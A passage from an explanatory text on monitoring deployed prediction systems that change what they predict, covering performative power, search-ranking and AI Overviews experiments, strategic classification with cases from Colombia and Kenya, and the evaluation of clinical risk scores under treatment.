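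They also prove that, for a large enough population, a holdout results in less harm than either never updating the score or retraining it on patients it has affected. The proof assumes the true risk keeps drifting and that harm depends on the score's squared error. Looking only at patients who had a score but no treatment cannot replace a holdout, because doctors chose whom to treat.

The main objection is that the women in the holdout bear a risk so that others can benefit. Earlier research had already found the pre-eclampsia score useful for deciding who should get aspirin, so a holdout would deny these women a known benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout is impossible where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. They consider a holdout easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care works well and mistakes are less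 serious.

Refusing to experiment is also risky, because the operators may never learn what their system does. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all if its influence is subtle, experiments are unethical, and no other method works. That seems too strict for a score whose benefit is well established, but reasonable for one whose benefit is only assumed.

The best time to experiment is usually before launch, when nobody knows whether the system helps. A hospital that can't introduce a score on every ward at once can choose the order of wards at random, which delays the benefit for some patients but doesn't withhold it for good. After launch, it could randomise only patients close to a treatment cut-off, where doctors are unsure what to do. Giving every patient a random prediction would be very hard to justify, since many would get care that their doctors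 had good reason to think was wrong.

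## Measuring how far a platform can move its users

An experiment shows what one change to a system did. A monitor with an unexplained drift often has a broader question, which is whether the system could have moved its users that far at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. Performative power is the largest average change that a platform could cause in its users by an action open to it:

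P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the population, and the sum runs over every person u in it.
- F is the set of actions the platform could take, such as deploying a different model.
- z(u) is the data on person u as things stand, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f.
- dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance.
- sup (the supremum) picks out the action with the largest effect.

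Suppose the news app could switch to any of three models, which would change the minutes a day that readers spend on sensational articles as follows:

| Model | Half of readers | Other half | Average change | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| B | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −4 | −2 | −3 | 3 |

The app's performative power is 5 minutes, because model B moves every reader by that much. An experiment on model A would find an effect of only 2 minutes, and an experiment on model B that compared group averages would find none. A measured effect is only a lower bound on performative power, because the experimenter may not have tried the most powerful action and because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Since any estimate has sampling error, the safe lower bound is the bottom of its confidence interval.

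### What the measurer has to choose

The population can be anyone the platform affects. Hardt and colleagues describe a video site that changes what viewers watch and also what creators film, because creators adjust the length and type of their videos to rank higher. The set of actions can include every model the company could build or only small changes to the current ranking. A narrow set is easier to test, but it leaves out redesigns that might have much larger effects.

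The choice of outcome and distance depends on the concern. For the burden on creators, the distance could be how much work it takes to change their videos, while for viewers it could reflect the harm the new videos do. A viewer's probability of clicking is a better outcome than a single click, because single clicks vary by chance even when the platform changes nothing. The measurer also has to decide how long after the action to record the outcome, which matters a lot if habits form slowly.

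The basic measure takes distances from the present state, so it describes what a platform could do next. To study past drift, a monitor can use the old model as the starting point and treat the releases since then as the actions.

### When ordinary learning is enough

A company can make its predictions more accurate by learning about people or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering gains little when performative power is low:

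PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

PR(θ) is the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. θ_SL is the model that ordinary learning selects from data collected under an earlier model, and θ_PO is the model with the lowest performative risk. L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change.

The 4 comes from adding two changes in loss, each at most 2LP. Each model in the set moves the data by at most P from their present state, so the data under any two models differ by at most 2P, and a model's loss differs by at most 2LP between the two datasets. On the old data, θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO. Switching each model from the old data to the data it produces changes its loss by at most 2LP, so θ_SL's loss can exceed θ_PO's by at most 4LP.

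If L = 1 and P is at most 0.01, ordinary learning comes within 0.04 of the best possible loss. If a monitor knows only that P is at least 0.01, the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also covers only prediction error, so a company with accurate predictions may still be changing its users in ways that matter to them.

### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

To examine what gives a firm this power, Hardt and colleagues use a model of strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision if the benefit exceeds the cost. Nobody accepts a cost greater than s, the extra value they get from the service over the best alternative. If K is the most change that one unit of cost can produce, then P ≤ 2Ks. The factor of 2 is needed because people may have already moved as far as they are willing to in one direction, and a new rule could draw them equally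 far in another.

A monopoly has the most power over its users because they have no good alternative. Personalisation adds to this power, because a single pass mark mainly moves people who are close to it, while a firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push everyone as far as they are willing to go.

In a simple model where two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition leaves neither firm any power to move its users at equilibrium, because users would leave whichever one demanded more. This assumes that people compare services and switch freely, which seems optimistic for something as habitual as a search engine. Users still adapt to the standard the firms share, and the firms could shift that standard by colluding. For a monitor at one small firm, drift caused by the whole industry's models may therefore count almost entirely as environmental.

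### The effect of position on a page

No one can test every action, so Hardt and colleagues suggest starting with one that platforms take constantly, reordering items. Suppose a platform scores its items and displays the top two. A small change to the scores could swap the two for every viewer at once, so the swap is one of the available actions. Let β be the change the swap causes in the share of viewers who choose the item that was originally first. The total change in what viewers choose is at least as large as the change for that one item, so P ≥ β. The proof assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses.

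Their example comes from Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who compared search ads that had narrowly won or lost the top slot. Ads in the second slot averaged 0.02326 clicks per impression, and ads in the top slot got 0.0048 more, an increase of 21%. An ad shown 100,000 times would get about 2,326 clicks in the second slot and 2,806 in the first.

The estimate comes from ads with nearly equal scores, and position may matter less when one ad suits the search much better. The 21% is also the effect on a single ad. Swapping two ads' positions moves clicks from one ad to the other, so it may hardly change the total. A monitor therefore can't use this figure to explain a 21% rise in all ad clicks.

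### An experiment on search results

Outsiders can run such experiments without the platform's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranged pages of search results. At each search, it hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and displayed the page that way. It could swap results or hide ads and shopping boxes (panels of products with pictures). The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently because they knew about the study.

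Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

| Change | Loss of clicks for the result that moved |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 42% |
| First result moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| First result moved down one place, with ads and shopping boxes added | 66% |

In the first row, the share of searches that led to a click on the result fell from 43% to 24%. The researchers report a relative loss of 44%, which matches these rounded shares.

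The 66% figure is much less certain and less general. It covers only searches where Google displayed a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks across all the arrangements. The extension couldn't add boxes, so the researchers compared pages where it had hidden the ads and boxes, against pages that kept them but had the first two results swapped.

Whichever result was on top got the most clicks on average. Click logs would therefore have seemed to confirm any of these rankings, as they do at a stable point. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than its replacements did, so the ranking also reflected what people wanted.

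The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, and these people may not search the way the public does. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain, so the result is less likely to be unique to this group.

### Removing AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied Google's AI summaries by randomly assigning 1,065 Americans to three groups for two weeks in early 2026. One group (396 people) used Google as usual. A browser extension hid the summaries from the second group (374) and sent the third (295) to AI Mode.

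About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results when they saw the summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the summaries cut clicks by about 38%. In Agarwal and Sen's later analysis, the figure is 39.8%. The extension changed nothing on searches that triggered no summary, so those searches provide a check. The two groups averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks on them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

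The whole effect came from searches with the summary at the top of the page. Position may not be the cause, because Google chose where to put each summary and may have put it lower for different kinds of question. The summaries had no clear effect on how often people searched, but a change of 10% in either direction is quite possible. The group without them made 5 fewer searches per person against an average of 98, with a standard error of 8.6.

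Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode group's lower rate of 0.36 clicks over all searches as exploratory because many people left the group or installed other software to escape it.

The effect on all searches depends on how many of them trigger a summary. If each summary cuts clicks by 38%, and searches with and without one would otherwise get equal numbers of clicks, the total loss varies widely between populations:

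| Searches | Share with a summary | Implied loss of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 5% |
| American panel, March 2025 | 18% | 7% |
| Participants in the experiment, early 2026 | 42% | 16% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions, spring 2026 | 64.7% | 25% |

The shares for trending queries come from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The panel comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The pages with and without summaries came from different searches, so the gap alone doesn't measure the summaries' effect.

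*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that the summaries reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 5%, compared with the same articles in German and French. This is compatible with a 38% effect per summary if few of the relevant searches triggered one. Xu and colleagues still cite an earlier estimate of about 15%.

### Whether influence could explain a drift

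Suppose a search company finds that clicks on outside websites fell by 12% in the year it introduced summaries. If 42% of its searches show a summary and each summary cuts clicks by 38%, the expected fall is 16%, which is large enough to explain the whole drift. If the experiment's users and summaries resemble the company's, other causes probably raised clicks by about 5%, since 0.84 × 1.05 ≈ 0.88.

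Now suppose clicks fell by 30%. The summaries would leave a further fall of about 17% unexplained, because 0.84 × 0.83 ≈ 0.70. The experiment's 16% is only a lower bound on the platform's effect, so it doesn't show that the world caused the rest. The company may also have changed its ranking or added more ads, and people who have used summaries for a year may have lost the habit of scrolling down.

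To show that the system can't explain a drift, the monitor needs an upper limit on its influence. There are a few ways to get one:

- **Exposure.** If a news site gets 30% of its visits through a search engine, rearranging the results can't directly remove more than 30% of its visits.
- **A holdout that ran throughout the period.** To explain past drift, a monitor need only consider what the platform actually did, not everything it could have done. If sensational reading rose by 6 points and the holdout gives an effect of 1 point, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7, the new models probably caused less than 2 of the 6 points. The old model's continuing influence and any interference between the groups could still account for some of the rest.
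- **Users' costs.** The bound P ≤ 2Ks is a ceiling too, but it depends on people weighing costs and benefits as the theory assumes.

The ceiling and the drift also have to be measured over the same group of people. A ceiling on the average distance users move limits the drift in the whole population's average, because an average can't move further than its members do on average. A small group may be much more responsive than everyone else, so it can move further than the ceiling.

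### What short experiments miss

A short experiment can understate or overstate the eventual effect. Powermeter chose a new arrangement for each search, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that altering one page didn't affect how people used the next. If Google permanently put worse results first, people might learn to distrust the top result, and moving a result down would then reduce its clicks by less. The 42% is therefore a lower bound on Google's immediate power over clicks, but not necessarily on its lasting power.

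Old habits can also persist in the group without the feature, as they can in a new holdout. Many of Agarwal and Sen's participants had probably been using AI Overviews for well over a year. After two weeks, the groups with and without summaries trusted AI-generated information about equally, but beliefs that form over years would hardly change in that time.

The comparison also misses producers' reactions because they affect both groups, as with the news app's publishers. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages the summaries cite, so publishers who lose visitors can lose ad revenue, which gives them a reason to write less. Zhang and colleagues linked AI Overviews and AI Mode to effects of this type on Reddit activity, which an experiment on individual searchers would have missed.

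### Use in competition policy

Regulators usually judge a firm's power by its share of a market or by how far its prices exceed its costs. Both measures are hard to apply to a free service that competes with several different kinds of product. Performative power can be measured without defining the market. If a regulator overlooks a rival service, users' ability to switch to it still reduces the effect that an experiment measures.

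Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Suppose 80% of visits to a rival comparison site come from Google, and 70% of those occur when the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that the site would lose 66% of its clicks in the first position and a fifth less, or 53%, in the second. Using the lower figure for both positions, Google could divert about 0.8 × 0.7 × 53% = 30% of the site's traffic. If the 66% is replaced with the 44% loss from a change of position alone, and that is also reduced by a fifth, the share diverted is about 20%. The 66% figure suits shopping searches better, but it is based on far fewer clicks.

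Regulators may struggle to get such measurements. *Open Platform Field Experiments*, a 2026 paper on research methods, points out that platforms have most of the ability to run experiments, while outsiders can observe less and often get low compliance, as in the AI Mode group.

Hardt and colleagues present performative power as a way to find markets worth investigating, and stress that power is not the same as harm. A search engine that ranks its rivals fairly can still move clicks by changing the order. Agarwal and Sen likewise say in their later article that their experiment does not establish a breach of competition law, because it does not address market definition or whether Google excluded competitors.

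The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) held that Google breached the Digital Markets Act by ranking its own services, including shopping and flights, more favourably than rivals in Google Search. According to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), the fine was €460 million and the finding did not cover AI Overviews. Repeating the Powermeter experiment would not show whether Google had complied, because the top position would attract clicks under any ranking. The Commission would also need records of where Google places its rivals.

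## Recognising people who adapt to a decision rule

People who apply for a loan or a university place want to influence the decision, unlike people who click on the top search result. Once applicants know what the decision rule measures, they may change the thing being measured. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a university that counts the books in applicants' homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads, and the university's own rule then causes drift in its data. A monitor has a fair chance of recognising this kind of drift, because it goes in the direction that the rule rewards.

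### The strategic classification model

The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each set of features. A person with features x then chooses new features y, at a cost c(x, y). The person's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

People the rule already accepts change nothing, and the rest change only if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the easiest change that would get them accepted.

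Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender approves everyone with at least 0.7. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit. An applicant at 0.6 pays 0.5 to reach the threshold and gains 1. An applicant at 0.4 would have to pay 1.5, which is more than approval is worth, so their score stays the same. The break-even point is 0.5, because 5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1. Everyone from 0.5 up to 0.7 therefore raises their score to exactly 0.7.

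Suppose also that each applicant's original score equals their probability of repaying. The change may affect only the score, or it may make people better borrowers:

| | Before | After, if only scores changed | After, if borrowers improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Average recorded score | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repayment among the approved | 85% | 75% | 79% |
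| Repayment at a score of 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The 79% is an average of the original 30% of applicants, who repay at 85%, and the new 20%, who repay at 70%.

The average score rises by only 0.02, so a monitor that tracks averages could miss a change that raised approvals by two-thirds. The repayment rate among approved applicants falls even if everyone who moved became a better borrower, because the newcomers only just qualify. A fall in that rate therefore doesn't prove gaming, and the repayment rate at the threshold is more informative.

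### Four signs and their other causes

The most visible sign of adaptation is bunching, a pile of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold and a shortage just below it. But bunching can also appear when staff nudge borderline scores over the threshold or when a formula rounds its results. If people who know they would fail don't apply, that leaves a gap even though nobody has changed anything. Honest improvement can cause bunching too, if people stop improving once they qualify. It helps to check whether the pile moves when the threshold does.

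Features that are easy to change should also shift more than those that are hard to change. Outside events can cause the same pattern; a price cut for text messages, for example, would increase texting even among people who have never heard of the rule. The monitor therefore needs a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect.

Another sign is a weaker link between scores and outcomes. A recession also weakens this link, but it would probably reduce repayment even among people with scores of 0.9, who had no reason to adapt. In the example, 90% of them still repay. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a recession may hit borderline borrowers hardest.

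Finally, the change may begin when the rule becomes public, but new rules often arrive with other reforms. People can also adapt before publication because, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out, secret rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Several signs at the same threshold are stronger evidence of adaptation than one, since few outside events would produce them all.

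The absence of bunching is much weaker evidence than its presence. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that if everyone responds perfectly, any adaptation leaves a jump at the threshold and an empty stretch below it. Real data often have neither. American credit scores from 2003 had a smooth distribution, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620. Restaurant ratings on Yelp had no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants can gain from fake reviews.

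On New York's high-school exit exams, unusually many scores fell at or just above the pass marks because teachers adjusted marks while grading. This bunching disappeared after grading reforms in 2012 largely stopped the practice. Students wanted to pass as much as before, but they couldn't aim for an exact mark. Bunching therefore mainly reveals people who know the rule precisely and can control the score.

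A small error in people's beliefs about the threshold is enough to hide the pile of scores there. Suppose the lender's true threshold is 0.7, but half the applicants think it is 0.65 and half think it is 0.75. The first group's efforts all fail because they stop at 0.65. In the second group, everyone who starts at 0.55 or above gets approved. Approvals rise to 37.5%, instead of the 50% expected if everyone knew the threshold, and no pile forms at 0.7. If beliefs varied continuously, the piles at 0.65 and 0.75 would also blur into a low hump.

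### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records and found no clear jump in the number of scores at 47 in the early years. The government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. A jump appeared in 1998 and grew until 2003.

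Camacho and Conover tested other explanations. If the economy had pushed many families just below 47, the same jump should have appeared in national household surveys, where nobody had a reason to cheat. The scores in those surveys were distributed smoothly. Officials might also have become better at finding poor families, but the balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods hardly changed.

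They also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in a national survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. A search for repeated answers finds these records, but a test for bunching at 47 would miss them because 31 is far below the threshold.

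The 45,000 records also had the same supervisor and data-entry person, which suggests that officials invented the answers. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, as one would expect if politicians were buying votes. Households reportedly hid assets or borrowed children too, but the strongest evidence is against officials. A monitor who looked only at the people being scored could easily have missed the main cause. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

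The lowered scores also rule out a regression discontinuity design at 47 like the one that Perdomo and colleagues used in Wisconsin.

### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a company that favours software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved the applicants. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions leave everyone's skill unchanged. The company's old records link contributions with skill in both cases, so the company can't use them to tell which is true.

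Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f causes as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the decision-maker cares about. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. In the lending example, I(f) is zero if only scores changed. If borrowers improved, it is 0.02, because a fifth of applicants became 10 percentage points likelier to repay on average. Since I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if most people who moved were gaming.

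Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on both the causal relationships and the effort needed to change what the rule measures, so checking whether it uses causes of Y is not enough. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the test score. A higher score doesn't make anyone more skilled, but if practising is the easiest way to raise it, applicants will practise and their skill will improve. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the variables.

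Outcomes alone may also fail to show whether people have improved. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) observe that the ability to manipulate a score can itself be a sign of quality. Suppose only half of the lender's applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 know how to raise their scores. These applicants are well organised and would have repaid at a rate of 70% anyway, while the rest repay at 50%. Repayment at the threshold would then be 70%, the same as when borrowers improve, even though nobody has improved.

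The lender could find out whether the rule has caused gaming or improvement by publishing it only in randomly chosen towns. In every town, it would then lend to a random sample of people who had scored between 0.5 and 0.7 before publication, whatever they score now. If these borrowers repay at 60% in both sets of towns, the rule has caused gaming. If they repay at 70% where people know the rule and 60% elsewhere, it has caused improvement. The test costs money because the lender has to approve some people it would normally reject. News of the rule may also spread between towns.

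Other approaches need fewer resources. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's adaptation to learn which features affect outcomes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites work that uses a series of published rules as instruments, or outside causes of change in people's features. If a lender gives savings more weight and applicants save more but repay no better, saving probably doesn't cause repayment. This inference fails if the economy changes along with the rule, as does any comparison before and after a release.

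### A field experiment in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya use data from applicants' phones to decide who gets credit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited more than 1,500 people in Nairobi. Some weeks, the app paid participants for a single behaviour, such as receiving calls. In others, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers assigned these challenges at random and gave some participants the exact formula. Control participants had no incentive to change, so any drift in their behaviour had outside causes.

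The payments for single behaviours let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. In their model, the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, so the behaviour shifts by the reward divided by a cost parameter. This parameter is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls (Björkegren and colleagues, 2026, online appendix). A reward of one US cent per text or call would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. A monitor who sees texting rise much more than calling has some evidence of gaming.

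Asking people hypothetical questions is a poor substitute for such an experiment. The most expensive of the seven behaviours used by the rules cost about 100 times as much to change as the cheapest, but participants' answers implied a ratio of only about 1.5. The experimental method can also work where a rule is already in use, but the operators still have to vary the rewards for each behaviour at random.

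Björkegren and colleagues used these costs to train rules that anticipate manipulation. One standard rule deducted about half a shilling for every text a person sent, while the robust version deducted a tenth. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that disclosing the formula worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and of robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), put the losses at 17% and 6%. The benefit of anticipating manipulation seems real, but its size is uncertain.

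The experiment is strong evidence that people adapt to a formula once they know it. It is weaker evidence of how much real lenders lose, because phone use was only weakly linked to the predicted traits. Twelve behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income before anyone had an incentive to change them. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether adapting can improve the traits themselves, since making more calls for a week is unlikely to raise anyone's income.

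### How people depart from the best response

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, studied how people respond when they can see each feature's weight. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were less equal. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started lower.

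These mistakes can cause drift in features that hardly affect the decision. Suppose a score gives savings a weight of 0.8 and the age of an account 0.2, but an applicant believes the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Both features start at 0.6, and the approval threshold is 0.7. If the account's age takes half as much effort to change as savings (perhaps by taking over a relative's old account), the applicant will raise it by 0.25, expecting the score to rise by 0.1. It rises by only 0.05, to 0.65, and the lender rejects the application. Someone monitoring only savings, the heavily weighted feature, would miss this adaptation.

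Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a lender can lose rather than benefit when applicants are bad at gaming its decision rule, because qualified people may stop short of the threshold while unqualified ones overshoot it.

Assuming perfect responses can also lead a lender to overreact. In the earlier example, the lender could raise the threshold to 0.9. If applicants responded perfectly, everyone between 0.7 and 0.9 would move up to 0.9, and the lender would approve exactly the 30% it originally wanted. But the people who moved would have to spend 0.5 each on average to get a loan they used to get without spending anything. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming perfect responses leads to the rule that puts the greatest burden on qualified people. If applicants didn't adapt at all, the new threshold would exclude two-thirds of the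 people the lender wanted to approve.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this over-defence. They also describe under-defence, in which people change more than the model predicts, for example because they fear rejection or overrate a small chance of success. Their method replaces the perfect response with one based on prospect theory, in which people give losses more weight than gains, judge results against a personal reference point and misjudge probabilities. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest a simpler model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This model seems a better starting point for most monitors because it has fewer quantities to estimate and already explains why bunching is often absent.

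### Who moves first

In the basic model, the decision-maker moves first and everyone else responds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past the current version. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do best to write emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted, so the spammers lead and the filter follows.

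Zrnic and colleagues describe how ride-hailing drivers sometimes agree to log off together, wait for the app's pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then log back on.

A monitor should look for different signs depending on whether the decision rule or the people subject to it change first. When the rule changes slowly, people adapt after each new version, so the date the drift starts is a useful clue. When the system reacts quickly, the data change first and the model afterwards. The drivers' trick would look like environmental drift, because the supply of drivers falls before the fare rises. To recognise it, the monitor would have to notice that many drivers log off at once and return when fares are high. A football match ending at the same time could produce part of this pattern, but drivers who were just busy elsewhere would not all return when fares peaked.

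Fast updating can benefit the decision-maker. Zrnic and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, both sides can prefer the arrangement in which the people lead. The proof assumes that people can change their features but not their true quality. The result is less favourable in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), which models many lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt strategies that have worked well. Unqualified borrowers can fake their information or improve, and faster retraining can lead to a state in which faking prevails.

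In another version of the model, strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify. Lenders relax their standards as borrowers improve, more borrowers then fake their qualifications, and lenders become strict again. A monitor could mistake this cycle for ordinary economic ups and downs. Comparing its timing with changes in default rates at lenders that use different rules would help distinguish the two, unless all the lenders adjust their standards together.

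## Monitoring predictions that change the outcome they predict

Clinical risk scores can look worse because they work, as the readmission model did when the nurses' phone calls succeeded.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, each of whom has a 40% risk of septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection) without extra treatment. Doctors give 80 of them early antibiotics, which halve the risk. On average, 8 of the 20 untreated patients and 16 of the 80 treated patients go into shock, 24 in total. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the predicted event) has fallen from 40% to 24%, although the model has not changed.

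The model also seems to catch a smaller share of cases. If 45 unflagged patients go into shock, its recorded share is 24 of 69 cases (35%), but it would have been 40 of 85 (47%) without the antibiotics.

Treatment can also hide a real decline:

| | Risk of flagged patients if untreated | Number treated | Cases of shock per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Doctors act on most flags | 40% | 80 | 24 |
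| Model gets worse and doctors act on fewer flags | 30% | 40 | 24 |

A monitor who saw only the last column would think that nothing had changed between the second row and the third.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model that works from hospital records. They relabelled the data as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented more of the bad outcomes. As both rates rose, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than guessing, although its predictions stayed the same. The AUC fell because successful treatment had removed the bad outcomes from the patients with the highest scores.

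### The model's accuracy or the patients' results

A hospital can monitor how accurate the model would be if treatment were fixed, for example if every patient got standard care. This helps it decide whether the model needs repair. It can also monitor whether patients do better when doctors use the model than they would under usual care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, takes the second approach and treats the model and the surrounding workflow as a single unit.

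In the table above, the hospital prevents 16 cases of shock per 100 flags in the second row and only 6 in the third. That is a serious decline, but it doesn't show how much of it the model caused. Ansari and colleagues point out that results may fail to improve because doctors distrust an accurate model or have no effective treatment, and that results may improve because of the season.

According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, included 6,877 patients at five hospitals who met the criteria for sepsis. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Nobody randomised response times, so staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*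 (2025) offers a stronger design for such questions by adapting the comparison of patients just above and below a cut-off to models that keep learning.

### A causal diagram for readmissions

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the model's own accuracy. Its example is a readmission model that gives two predictions for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment after five days and one without. The doctor sees both predictions and then decides whether to schedule the appointment.

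Their causal diagram contains these variables:

- X is what the hospital knows about the patient.
- f is the model's pair of predictions.
- Z is anything else that affects the doctor's choice, such as how well the model has done lately.
- A is the treatment, which is 1 if the patient gets an appointment and 0 if not.
- Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the patient returns.

X, f and Z all influence A. The prediction affects the outcome only through the treatment. The hospital wants to know Y(0) and Y(1), the outcomes the patient would have without and with an appointment, but it sees only one of them.

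The diagram leaves out other ways the model can distort its own record. Doctors may consult it only for difficult cases. Emergency staff may be quicker to readmit a patient who had a high score last time, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Looking only at untreated patients

The simplest remedy is to ignore everyone who got extra treatment, but doctors choose whom to treat, as they did with the pre-eclampsia score. Suppose the 100 patients flagged for septic shock consist of two equal groups whose untreated risks are 60% and 20%, so the average is still 40%. Doctors treat more of the first group:

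| Untreated risk | Flagged | Treated | Left untreated | Shock among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 3 |

Six of the 20 untreated patients go into shock. That is 30%, so the model still looks worse than it is.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by letting each untreated patient also represent similar patients who were treated. Patients in the first group had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient counts as 10. In the second group the chance was 30%, so each counts as 3⅓. The weighted number of cases is 3 × 10 + 3 × 3⅓ = 40 out of 100, which is correct.

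The weights are correct only if the hospital has recorded every reason for treatment that is also linked to the outcome. If doctors treat patients who look grey but nobody records this, the untreated patients will be healthier than their records suggest. The method also requires overlap, because a group in which everyone gets treated has no untreated patients to represent it. Such groups become more likely as doctors come to trust the model.

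Randomising treatment removes the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment, because the hospital sets the treatment probabilities itself. Without randomisation, the hospital has to estimate them. Feng and colleagues recommend that after launch, the hospital spend a period only learning how doctors respond to the scores before it starts monitoring. If the doctors' habits change later, the weights become wrong.

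### Three standards for the model

Feng and colleagues compare three monitoring criteria, which are rules for what counts as acceptable performance. All three concern outcomes under a fixed treatment.

1. **Average accuracy.** The positive predictive value and its counterpart for patients predicted to stay well must both remain above set levels. This is easy to explain, but a decline in one group of patients can disappear in the average.
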